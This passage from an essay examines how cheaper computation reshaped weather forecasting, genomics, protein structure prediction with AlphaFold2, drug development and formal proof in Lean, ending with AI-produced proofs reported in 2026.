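Since about 2023, forecasters have also had models that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving the equations of physics. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics model on over 90% of 1,380 measures and made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. GraphCast's developers made the comparison.

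ECMWF began running its own machine-learning model, AIFS, alongside its physics model in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS brought gains of up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July, ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that runs at a lower resolution than the physics model (ECMWF, 2025), so part of the saving comes from a coarser grid. The US weather agency NOAA introduced a machine-learning model in December 2025 that, according to Lee, uses 0.3% of the computing its physics model needs.

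The computing needed for a forecast fell abruptly. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a thousandfold reduction in computing time takes about 15 years. Accuracy has changed less. Advisers quoted in a 2026 ECMWF newsletter noted that machine-learning forecasts led on many measures but had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. Physics-based forecasts were still improving. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that errors in the ensemble forecast of surface temperature and wind fell by 10%.

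The new models are weakest on weather with the fewest past examples. A paper in *Science Advances* in May 2026, which Lee describes, found that ECMWF's physics model consistently beat GraphCast and two other machine-learning models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Richardson had similarly objected to the index of old weather maps because he saw no reason to expect it to contain the present map. Modern models are far more flexible than an index, since they can combine patterns from many days, but record-breaking weather is by definition outside their training data.

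Forecasts that take little computation may make new uses possible. In November 2026 ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described real-time forecasts made directly from observations, without first using a physics model to reconstruct the current state of the atmosphere. A month later ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead. If these longer-range forecasts prove reliable, they will be a better candidate for a change in kind than a 20% gain at ranges forecasters already cover.

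### Calculations with unexpected results

Unlike weather forecasts, most research calculations have no strict deadline. They are limited more loosely by how much work anyone is willing to do for an uncertain result. When computers reduced that work, researchers began to try things out, and some of the results led to questions that nobody had asked.

The Monte Carlo method began in 1946, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recovering from an illness, tried to work out the chance of winning a game of solitaire. There were too many combinations to count, so he thought of playing a hundred games and counting the wins instead. He and von Neumann applied this idea to neutrons in a bomb at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The calculation follows one neutron at a time and uses random numbers to decide how far it travels and whether it then bounces off an atom, is absorbed by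 it or splits it. The averages over enough neutrons approximate the behaviour of the whole. Von Neumann set out a plan in a letter of March 1947, and ENIAC ran the first of these calculations in the spring of 1948.

Enrico Fermi had already used random sampling by hand for neutron problems in the 1930s. But the method's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. A hundred games give the chance of winning to within about five percentage points, and getting within half a point takes ten thousand. Running that many trials by hand is infeasible for most problems but routine on a computer.

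The neutron runs answered questions that Los Alamos already had, so at first only the method was new. In 1957, William Wood and J. D. Jacobson used Monte Carlo to simulate hard spheres that do not attract one another, while Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated the spheres' motion step by step. Both teams found signs that the spheres freeze into a crystal when packed closely enough. This was surprising because many physicists had assumed that freezing needs an attractive force.

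Fermi, Ulam and John Pasta planned an experiment on the Los Alamos computer MANIAC, which Mary Tsingou programmed. They simulated a vibrating string as a row of up to 64 particles joined by springs. With perfect springs, a vibration of one shape keeps its energy for ever. The team made the springs slightly imperfect and started the string in its simplest shape. They expected the energy to spread among all the possible shapes and meant to measure how quickly it did. Their 1955 report, *Studies of Nonlinear Problems*, reports that the energy instead moved among a few of the simplest shapes and then returned almost entirely to the first. Ten years later Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal linked the effect to solitons, which they had also found by computer. Solitons are solitary waves that pass through one another and keep their shape.

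In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a simple weather model with 12 variables on a small office computer. He wanted it to produce weather that never repeated itself, as a test for statistical forecasting. To look at one stretch again, he restarted the model with numbers from an earlier printout. The machine stored six decimal places but printed only three, so 0.506127 became 0.506. The second run followed the first for a while, then the two drifted apart, with the difference doubling about every four days of simulated weather. After about two months the runs had nothing in common. This is consistent with the size of the rounding error, since 0.000127 grows to about 1 after 13 doublings, or 52 days.

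Lorenz published a simpler example in 1963, in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*. The general idea was older. Bauer and colleagues note that Henri Poincaré recognised early in the twentieth century that small changes in starting conditions can lead to very different forecasts, and that in the 1950s a meteorologist estimated how such errors grow. But Lorenz's system let anyone with a computer watch this happen.

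His result also helps explain the slow progress of forecasting. If errors double every *d* days, the useful range of a forecast is:

range = d × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Each halving of the starting error adds only *d* days to the forecast's range, however good the forecast already is. Exponential improvement in the data and the model therefore produces only a linear gain in range. In the real atmosphere, the gain is smaller than the formula predicts because errors at small scales grow much faster. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for reliable forecasts of severe weather at one to two weeks.

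### Hamming's rule

Computer scientists often credit Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Los Alamos and then at Bell Laboratories, with the rule that a tenfold change in speed brings fundamentally new effects. The usual example is that people walk at about 4 miles an hour, drive at 40 and fly at 400, and each increase in speed changed where they could live and work.

The forecast calculation took 24 hours in 1950 but only five minutes two years later, which made a useless forecast usable. This supports him. But when Lynch ran the program on a laptop in the 2000s, its main loop took about 0.03 seconds, roughly ten thousand times faster again. The extra speed did not make that forecast more useful, because five minutes was already soon enough.

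Forecasters spent the speed on bigger calculations instead, which gives the rule a fairer test. From ENIAC to ECMWF's 2006 computers there were ten tenfold increases. A generous count of new effects over that time comes to about five:

- forecasts that arrived before the weather, in the mid-1950s
- simulations of the general circulation, which Norman Phillips began at about the same time with a month of weather on a grid of 16 by 17 points
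- routine forecasts from equations close to Richardson's, in 1966
- the first useful British forecasts of rain, in 1972
- ensembles, in the early 1990s

Each of these also needed new methods. The other increases brought finer grids and better scores. People would draw up different lists, but it is hard to find ten examples.

A tenfold increase in computing speed makes little difference to some problems. A computer that tries every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ cases to check, so a machine ten times as fast can handle only about three more choices in the same time. In a Monte Carlo calculation, ten times as many trials cut the error by a factor of about 3.2. Either gain may still matter if it carries a researcher over a threshold. Computers became fast enough to help prove the four colour theorem in 1976, for example. It is therefore useful to look for the next threshold and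 estimate how far away it is.

### What could be predicted beforehand

Richardson estimated that distance for weather forecasting in 1922. His answer of 64,000 people was too low by a factor of 16 if the aim was a global forecast with time to spare. If speed doubles every 18 months, an error of that size changes the date at which the calculation becomes useful by only six years. Richardson could say how much speed the job needed, but he had no growth rate from which to predict when it would arrive, and expected it only "some day in the dim future".

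By 1946 von Neumann could compare the calculation with a particular machine, the Princeton computer, and he tentatively concluded that it would be able to do the work. In 1950 Charney and colleagues predicted that the Princeton computer would take about half an hour on a grid twice as dense as the one used on ENIAC. Anyone who read their paper then had good reason to expect timely forecasts within a few years.

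It was harder to tell whether the forecasts would be any good. Few meteorologists thought that a single-layer model could make a useful prediction, and Charney later said the team had been "rather surprised" by how well it did. The three-layer model looked better in theory but failed in 1955. Estimates of speed did not help anyone foresee the later surprises at Los Alamos and in Lorenz's office, because the researchers had set out to measure something else.

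## Sequencing, protein structure and the removal of bottlenecks

Richardson's forecast needed sound starting data as well as fast arithmetic. Most research projects also depend on several steps, and the slowest step largely sets the pace. A better tool for any other step saves little time at first, but it can become far more valuable once someone speeds up the slowest step.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *f* of the original working time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then:

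speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them for analysis. Software that does the analysis 100 times as fast cuts those 60 days to 0.6, so the whole project takes 40.6 days, about 2.5 times as fast as before. Even instant analysis would leave the other 40 days of work. The table shows what happens when the same hundredfold speedup covers more of the project.

| Share of the work sped up | Days left out of 100 | Speedup |
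|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.80 | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| 0.90 | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 17 times |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 50 times |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 100 times |

If engineers automate one more percentage point of the work every month, the project runs about nine times as fast after 90 months. Ten months later it runs 100 times as fast, and half of that final speed is gained in the last month. Yet each month saves the same amount of time, just under one day. A patient waiting for one result would notice steady progress, while a laboratory with a long queue of projects would see its yearly output rise sharply at the end.

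Automation rarely proceeds at a steady pace to the end, though. Engineers tend to automate the easy work first, so a field could spend years at a fivefold or tenfold speedup while the last few tasks remain hard to automate. Amdahl's formula also assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that nobody redesigns the project around the faster step.

### When one input can partly replace another

Researchers do redesign projects. A chemist with cheap computing can simulate a million molecules and then test only the best hundred in the laboratory, which replaces some laboratory work with calculation. Economists describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two inputs, it is:

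Y = (a·X₁^ρ + (1 − a)·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the output, such as the number of finished projects. *X₁* and *X₂* are the amounts of the two inputs, here calculation and laboratory tests, and *a* is the weight of the first input, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If calculation becomes 1% cheaper relative to laboratory tests, researchers use about σ% more calculation per test. The exponent ρ is a convenient way of writing σ into the formula.

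The next table starts with one unit of each input and equal weights, which gives an output of 1. It then increases the first input and keeps the second at one unit.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the first input | Output with unlimited first input |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | unlimited |
| very large | 50.5 | unlimited |

At σ = 0.5 the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with *a* in place of *f*. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

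Jones and Tonetti also estimated that about 87% of the American private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have occurred if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at their historical rate. In Amdahl's terms, most of the gain depended on raising *f*, because increasing *s* on the same tasks soon stopped helping. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's account of which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

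The formula's result depends most on σ, which few people have measured for research. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in the wider economy. Its value for computing and human effort in AI research is a central point of dispute in the debate over whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves.

### The falling cost of a genome

For a long time, reading DNA was the slow and expensive step in much of genetics. In 2004, a good draft of a human-sized genome took 100 machines, three to four months and about $10 million, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). That year the institute began funding new methods, aiming to cut the cost first to $100,000 and eventually to $1,000.

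The machines of 2004 used Sanger sequencing, which sorts copies of a DNA fragment by length in a thin tube and reads 500 to 600 letters at a time. Second-generation machines, which the large American centres adopted around the start of 2008, mostly read much shorter pieces, of 75 to 150 letters, but they read a vast number at once. Short pieces are harder to fit together, so a laboratory has to read the genome more times. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* assumes 6 passes for Sanger machines and 30 for the main short-read ones. For a genome of 3 billion letters, that means reading 18 billion letters with the old method and 90 billion with the new, which was still far cheaper.

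NHGRI put the cost of sequencing a genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $7 million in October 2007. The cost fell to about $340,000 by October 2008, under $8,000 by October 2011 and around $500 in 2022. Until 2007 it had halved about every 20 months, close to the pace at which computer chips improve. The institute describes the break from that pace in January 2008 as sudden and profound.

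By AI Impacts' measure, however, the fall between October 2007 and October 2008 is not quite a substantial discontinuity. At the old rate it would have taken about seven years, so it brought about six years of extra progress. The cost then kept falling quickly for three more years, so the episode was closer to a change in slope than a single leap. After 2011 the decline slowed, and the cost took more than two and a half years to halve.

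The institute's method makes the break look sharper than it was. Its figures cover only Sanger machines up to October 2007 and only second-generation machines from January 2008, but the new machines were already in use in 2007. Laser Focus World's *Manufacturers race toward the $1000 genome* reports that a laboratory sequenced the genome of James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, that year in two months for $2 million to $3 million. For its figures since 2008, the institute also assumes that researchers can line up the short pieces against an existing human genome, so the fast machines depended on a genome that slower machines had already produced. Sequencing a species without such a guide takes more passes and costs more.

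Cheap sequencing changed what geneticists could attempt. The $10 million that bought one genome in 2004 would buy 10,000 at $1,000 each, enough to compare people who have a disease with people who don't. In 2023 UK Biobank, a British health study, released the genomes of about half a million participants. The short-read machines also suited ancient bones, where DNA survives only in small fragments, and in 2010 a team published a draft of the Neanderthal genome. Biologists sequenced so many microbes, plants and animals that public databases now hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

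Other costs then began to dominate. NHGRI's figures exclude the cost of checking quality, assembling the genome and interpreting it. If sequencing accounts for $9 million of a $10 million project and becomes a hundred times cheaper, the project then costs $1.09 million, of which sequencing is 8%. Another hundredfold fall in the price of sequencing would save less than $90,000.

### Half a century of protein structures

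A DNA sequence specifies which amino acids make up a protein, but biologists cannot read the protein's shape directly from it. Proteins are chains of amino acids, usually drawn from 20 kinds, that fold into particular three-dimensional shapes. The shape largely determines what a protein does and which drugs can attach to it.

Researchers worked out the first protein structures in the 1950s with X-ray crystallography. In this method, they grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it, and calculate the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Hill and Stein estimate that each structure costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Many attempts fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that a large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 completed fewer than 3% of its chosen targets.

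Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It now holds around 130,000 distinct structures, which cover less than 0.1% of known proteins. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that even in human proteins, decades of work had covered only 17% of the amino acids. Cheap sequencing widened the gap between known proteins and known structures every year.

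Calculating a protein's shape from its sequence would close the gap, but trying every shape is impossible. By one classic estimate, a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, a search would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Biologists therefore looked for shortcuts. They noticed early on that proteins with similar sequences have similar shapes, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), a review from Google DeepMind. A known structure could serve as a template for its relatives, but predictions were poor for proteins without known relatives.

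In 1994 computational biologists set up a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which they have held every two years since. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published and give the entrants only the sequences. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes a three-week deadline for returning a prediction. The main score, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines, checks one carbon atom in each amino acid:

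score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, P₂ is the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 30%, 50%, 75% and 95% of its atoms inside the four limits scores 62.5. The assessors considered a prediction that scored 90 roughly as accurate as an experimentally determined structure.

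### The scores of 2016, 2018 and 2020

Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 in contests up to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold2, averaged nearly 90 in 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives AlphaFold2's median score as 92.4 and reports that one assessor, who did not yet know which group had made the predictions, thought it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

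These figures set a lower limit on the size of both jumps. If the best score had risen from zero in 1994 to 40 in 2016, the trend would have been 1.8 points a year. The 20 points gained in the two years to 2018 would then equal 11 years of progress, 9 more than the trend predicts. Including the 2018 score raises the trend to 2.5 points a year, so the 30 points gained in the two years to 2020 would equal 12 years of progress, 10 more than predicted. The real starting score was above zero, so the earlier rate was slower and both jumps were larger than these estimates. AlphaFold2 therefore qualifies as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, measured against a straight-line trend.

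Jumper, Evans and colleagues published the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (July 2021). Mohnen and Gans list its three inputs: the protein's sequence, a set of related sequences from other species, and, optionally, a known structure as a template. The related sequences supply most of the information. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Pairs that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the fold.

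AlphaFold2's neural network learned to turn such clues into a shape by training on about 170,000 experimental structures and on its own confident predictions for sequences with no solved structure. DeepMind used 128 processors designed for machine learning, which was considerable computing power but not extraordinary for a large technology company.

Every serious competitor had access to the same archive and the same sequences, so the data alone cannot explain AlphaFold2's lead. On the hardest targets of 2020, it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60, about the level DeepMind had reached two years earlier. AlphaFold2 used a new network that processed all the evidence about a protein together and repeatedly refined its estimate of the distances between amino acids.

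But the network would have achieved little without the data. AlphaFold2's confidence falls for proteins with few known relatives because it has few paired changes to learn from. The contest was another accumulated resource, since it had given predictors a fair test for 26 years. Other groups had also improved a good deal by 2020. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) credits decades of experimental structures and the gradual growth of statistical methods, and calls the results of adding neural networks to them "explosive".

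In July 2021 DeepMind released its code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including nearly every human protein. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. For most of them, finding a usable structure went from an expensive project with a high risk of failure to a search that takes seconds. This is a change in kind by the definition used here and, unusually, the measured trend was also discontinuous.

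### What changed in the laboratory

Hill and Stein counted about 61,600 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no slowdown after AlphaFold2's release, though it would have been reasonable to expect structural biologists to do fewer experiments. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* continued to publish experimental structures at about the same rate.

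One reason is that a predicted structure gives researchers only part of the information they need. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares predictions with experimental data for 102 crystal structures and notes that they leave out drugs and other molecules attached to the protein. Hill and Stein cite an estimate from the same team that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 positions with the highest confidence are noticeably out of place. Proteins also change shape as they work, while AlphaFold2 typically predicts a single default shape. Another possible explanation, according to Hill and Stein, is that experts simply prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

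AlphaFold2 did speed up one step in solving protein structures by X-ray crystallography. A crystal's X-ray pattern shows how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and researchers need both to locate the atoms. They usually start with the known structure of a related protein and adjust it until it fits the data. Before 2021, they used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a solved relative than for those with one. By early 2024, the gap had shrunk to less than 10 points. When researchers solved a protein without a solved relative this way, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

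At first, many structural biologists also needed help to run the software. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that AlphaFold's effect on their collaborations with computer scientists shrank from 2022 to 2024. The paper attributes this decline to simpler tools and better tutorials.

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led experimenters to study unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one's structure AlphaFold2 could predict confidently. Structure deposits for a fully covered protein rose by 41% relative to one with no coverage, and follow-up studies of proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. Researchers did not solve more proteins for the first time, and those they did solve tended to be close relatives of proteins already solved. Mohnen and Gans worry that later AI systems will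 be trained on more data about familiar proteins and less about distantly related ones.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They grouped proteins into families and measured the share of experimental work that went to families nobody had studied before. This share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold2. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been under the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in families for which it makes high-confidence predictions.

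The two studies measure different things. A family can be new to the archive even if it has a moderately close relative there, and a share can stop falling without any increase in first structures. Mohnen and Gans also compare proteins with one another, so their 41% doesn't mean that the total number of experiments rose by that much. Their method controls better for differences between proteins, while Sun and colleagues describe more directly what the field as a whole did. Neither study shows a sudden shift towards unfamiliar proteins.

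The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, reports a much more favourable figure. Google DeepMind (2025) summarises the result as an increase of more than 40% in novel experimental structures among researchers who use AlphaFold2. The lab says that it had support from Google DeepMind but kept control of its analysis. Part of the increase may reflect who the users are, since Hill and Stein cite work showing that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2.

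### From structures to drugs

Biologists in other fields now had protein structures they could not get before. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that did, and found that basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. They give the example of Andrea Pauli, who had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 supplied the structure of a little-known sperm protein, which led the team to suggest that it joins two others to form the partner that the egg protein recognises. The team then had to confirm this with experiments.

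Hill and Stein found no such rise in the next step, where chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Three years after the release, published tests had not shifted towards the newly predicted proteins. The data are noisy and omit much of drug companies' private work, so Hill and Stein could have missed a modest effect. A structure is also of little use to a drug company until slower biological work has shown that the protein matters in a disease.

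Animal studies and clinical trials come after that. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. If finding the structure takes one year of a 12-year programme, a computer that finds it instantly shortens the programme to 11 years, a speedup of 9%.

The drug rentosertib shows how this works even when AI speeds up more than one step. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company has said it got from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies in about 18 months, work that often takes several years.

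The trials have been much slower. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, the Phase 2 trials were to follow four groups of patients for 12 weeks, and the Chinese trial began in April 2023. GeneOnline reports that it involved 71 patients, or about 18 per group. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average by the end. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* gives a loss of 20.3 millilitres for the comparison group. These results are encouraging, but groups this small can't settle whether a drug works.

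The Phase 3 trial is designed to follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced the start of the programme on 7 July 2026. A second company statement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), reports that the first patient received the drug on 9 September, nearly three and a half years after Phase 2 began. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, according to the same statement. The time from the start of Phase 2 to approval would then be about six and a half to seven and a half years. If the AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug at most about 18 months sooner.

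Insilico saved some time in the clinic by skipping the usual second part of Phase 2 in China and going straight to Phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This removed a step but didn't make any trial run faster, and design software cannot shorten a year of monitoring patients' lungs.

AI could still help at this stage by sending better candidates into trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better choices of target and molecule raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need five candidates per approved drug instead of ten, even if each trial took as long as before. One drug that has not finished Phase 3 is too little evidence to tell whether this is happening.

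Regulators can also shorten the wait. Hill and Stein describe saquinavir, a drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to multiply. Researchers published the enzyme's structure in 1989, and American regulators approved the drug in 1995. The process took about six years because regulators had created faster routes to approval during the AIDS epidemic.

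## Proof assistants and the cost of checking

Like drug developers, mathematicians have sometimes waited years to learn whether a result was right. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than oranges in a grocer's pyramid. The proof combined about 300 pages of argument with extensive computer calculation. In 2003 a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of the calculations.

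A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof. For decades these programs made checking far more reliable but also far more laborious, because someone first had to rewrite the whole proof in a formal language. In 2026 AI systems took over much of this rewriting, and some rewrites that would have taken a team years took days.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in the same language. In a short example, de Moura defines a number *n* as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some *k*, and states the theorem that if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd. To prove it, the user has to supply a number *m* with n × n = 2m + 1. Because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, the choice m = 2k² + 2k works, and Lean checks the algebra.

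Lean displays what still needs a proof while the user writes. A user can postpone a step by typing "sorry", a placeholder that, as *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates, closes any goal, true or false. Lean tracks which theorems depend on "sorry", so a reader can confirm that a finished proof doesn't.

Lean accepts a proof only if a small component called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules of Lean's logic, whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote it. Bugs in the rest of Lean therefore can't let a false proof through. To guard against a bug in the kernel itself, users can also export a proof and run it through checkers written by other people.

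Most proofs also rely on a library. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, in 2017. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Anyone who needs a standard result can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again, so each addition reduces the work needed for later proofs.

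### Formal proof before 2026

Under the four colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to work through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof 29 years later, in 2005, in an older proof assistant, Coq.

Hales responded to his referees by starting a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014 using two other proof assistants. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, or roughly 100 lines per person per working day. A faster kernel would have saved little of that time, since most of it went into writing the proof.

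Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, doubted one of his own proofs. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that it had so many interacting parts that he knew he might have missed something. He wrote it down in November 2019 and a year later asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether Lean could check it. Johan Commelin led the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which finished in July 2022. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), the proof needed only minor corrections, and the team verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

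These projects slowly added to what mathematicians could check. In 2025 Buzzard helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory, a body of number theory from the early twentieth century. He later wrote that a formal proof of the theory's main global results "seemed like a fantasy" at the time.

### From translation to discovery

The change began with autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal version. Hales lists several milestones. The first, in September 2025, was the prime number theorem, for which people still had to help whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology produced in two weeks. In March the company Math Inc. formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, and in May a group at Meta formalized much of 26 textbooks.

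Models were also finding new results. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard describes a counterexample that ChatGPT produced in May to a claim of Paul Erdős. It relied on a deep theorem whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Within a week a company had formalized everything except that theorem. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that the company's model Sol had formalized the theorem too, in three weeks and 1.2 million lines. In doing so, Sol proved hard parts of global class field theory.

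In July a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page argument in which Sol answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard refused to read AI-written mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line version written by Anthropic's model Fable. He confirmed in less than five minutes that it stated the right result and compiled.

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It published Lean versions and said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

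The next case was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, and Buzzard had been leading an effort to formalize a proof since 2024. From 7 to 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized a complete proof, following a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. On the fifth morning, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major step, but they finished it that evening.

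| Formal text | Authors | Time | Lines | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, 2017 to 2026 | over 700 people | nine years | 2.3 million | about 700 |
| Erdős counterexample, 2026 | Sol | three weeks | 1.2 million | about 57,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | Claude agents | 11 days | 13 million | about 1.2 million |

Lines are a poor measure of progress, since models write at great length. At Mathlib's average pace, the Fermat proof's 13 million lines would take about 50 years to add. But when Anthropic researchers and Claude later rewrote another huge AI proof, they made it more than 200 times shorter. If the Fermat proof shrank as much, it would be about 58,000 lines, or less than three months of Mathlib's growth.

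Time and money are better measures, though they also give different answers. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million, and Claude took 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the run's output would cost $300,000 at the list price of a similar model. On that estimate, the run would have cost roughly a quarter of the grant and taken less than 1/150 of the time. Buzzard's grant also covers work the agents did not do, such as adding number theory to Mathlib in a form its reviewers will accept.

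On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach a singularity, where the equations fail, if a smooth outside force acts on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and that a different model then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version of the proof. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, whose results took its models an average of three hours each.

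On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and his collaborators announced three more results. He and Tristan Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, and the two proved the same for the related Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. Alpöge also worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One form of the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to *n* differs from a standard estimate by little more than the square root of *n*. For n = 10¹⁶, the difference is on the order of 10⁸. AI had already proved a weaker version that allows a difference of about n^(7/8), or 10¹⁴. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the weaker version already had most of the consequences for number theory.

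The Riemann proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge says he also generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but thought it inappropriate to publish something nobody could read.

### Buzzard's four checks

Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had posed four questions for judging any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis within about a day.

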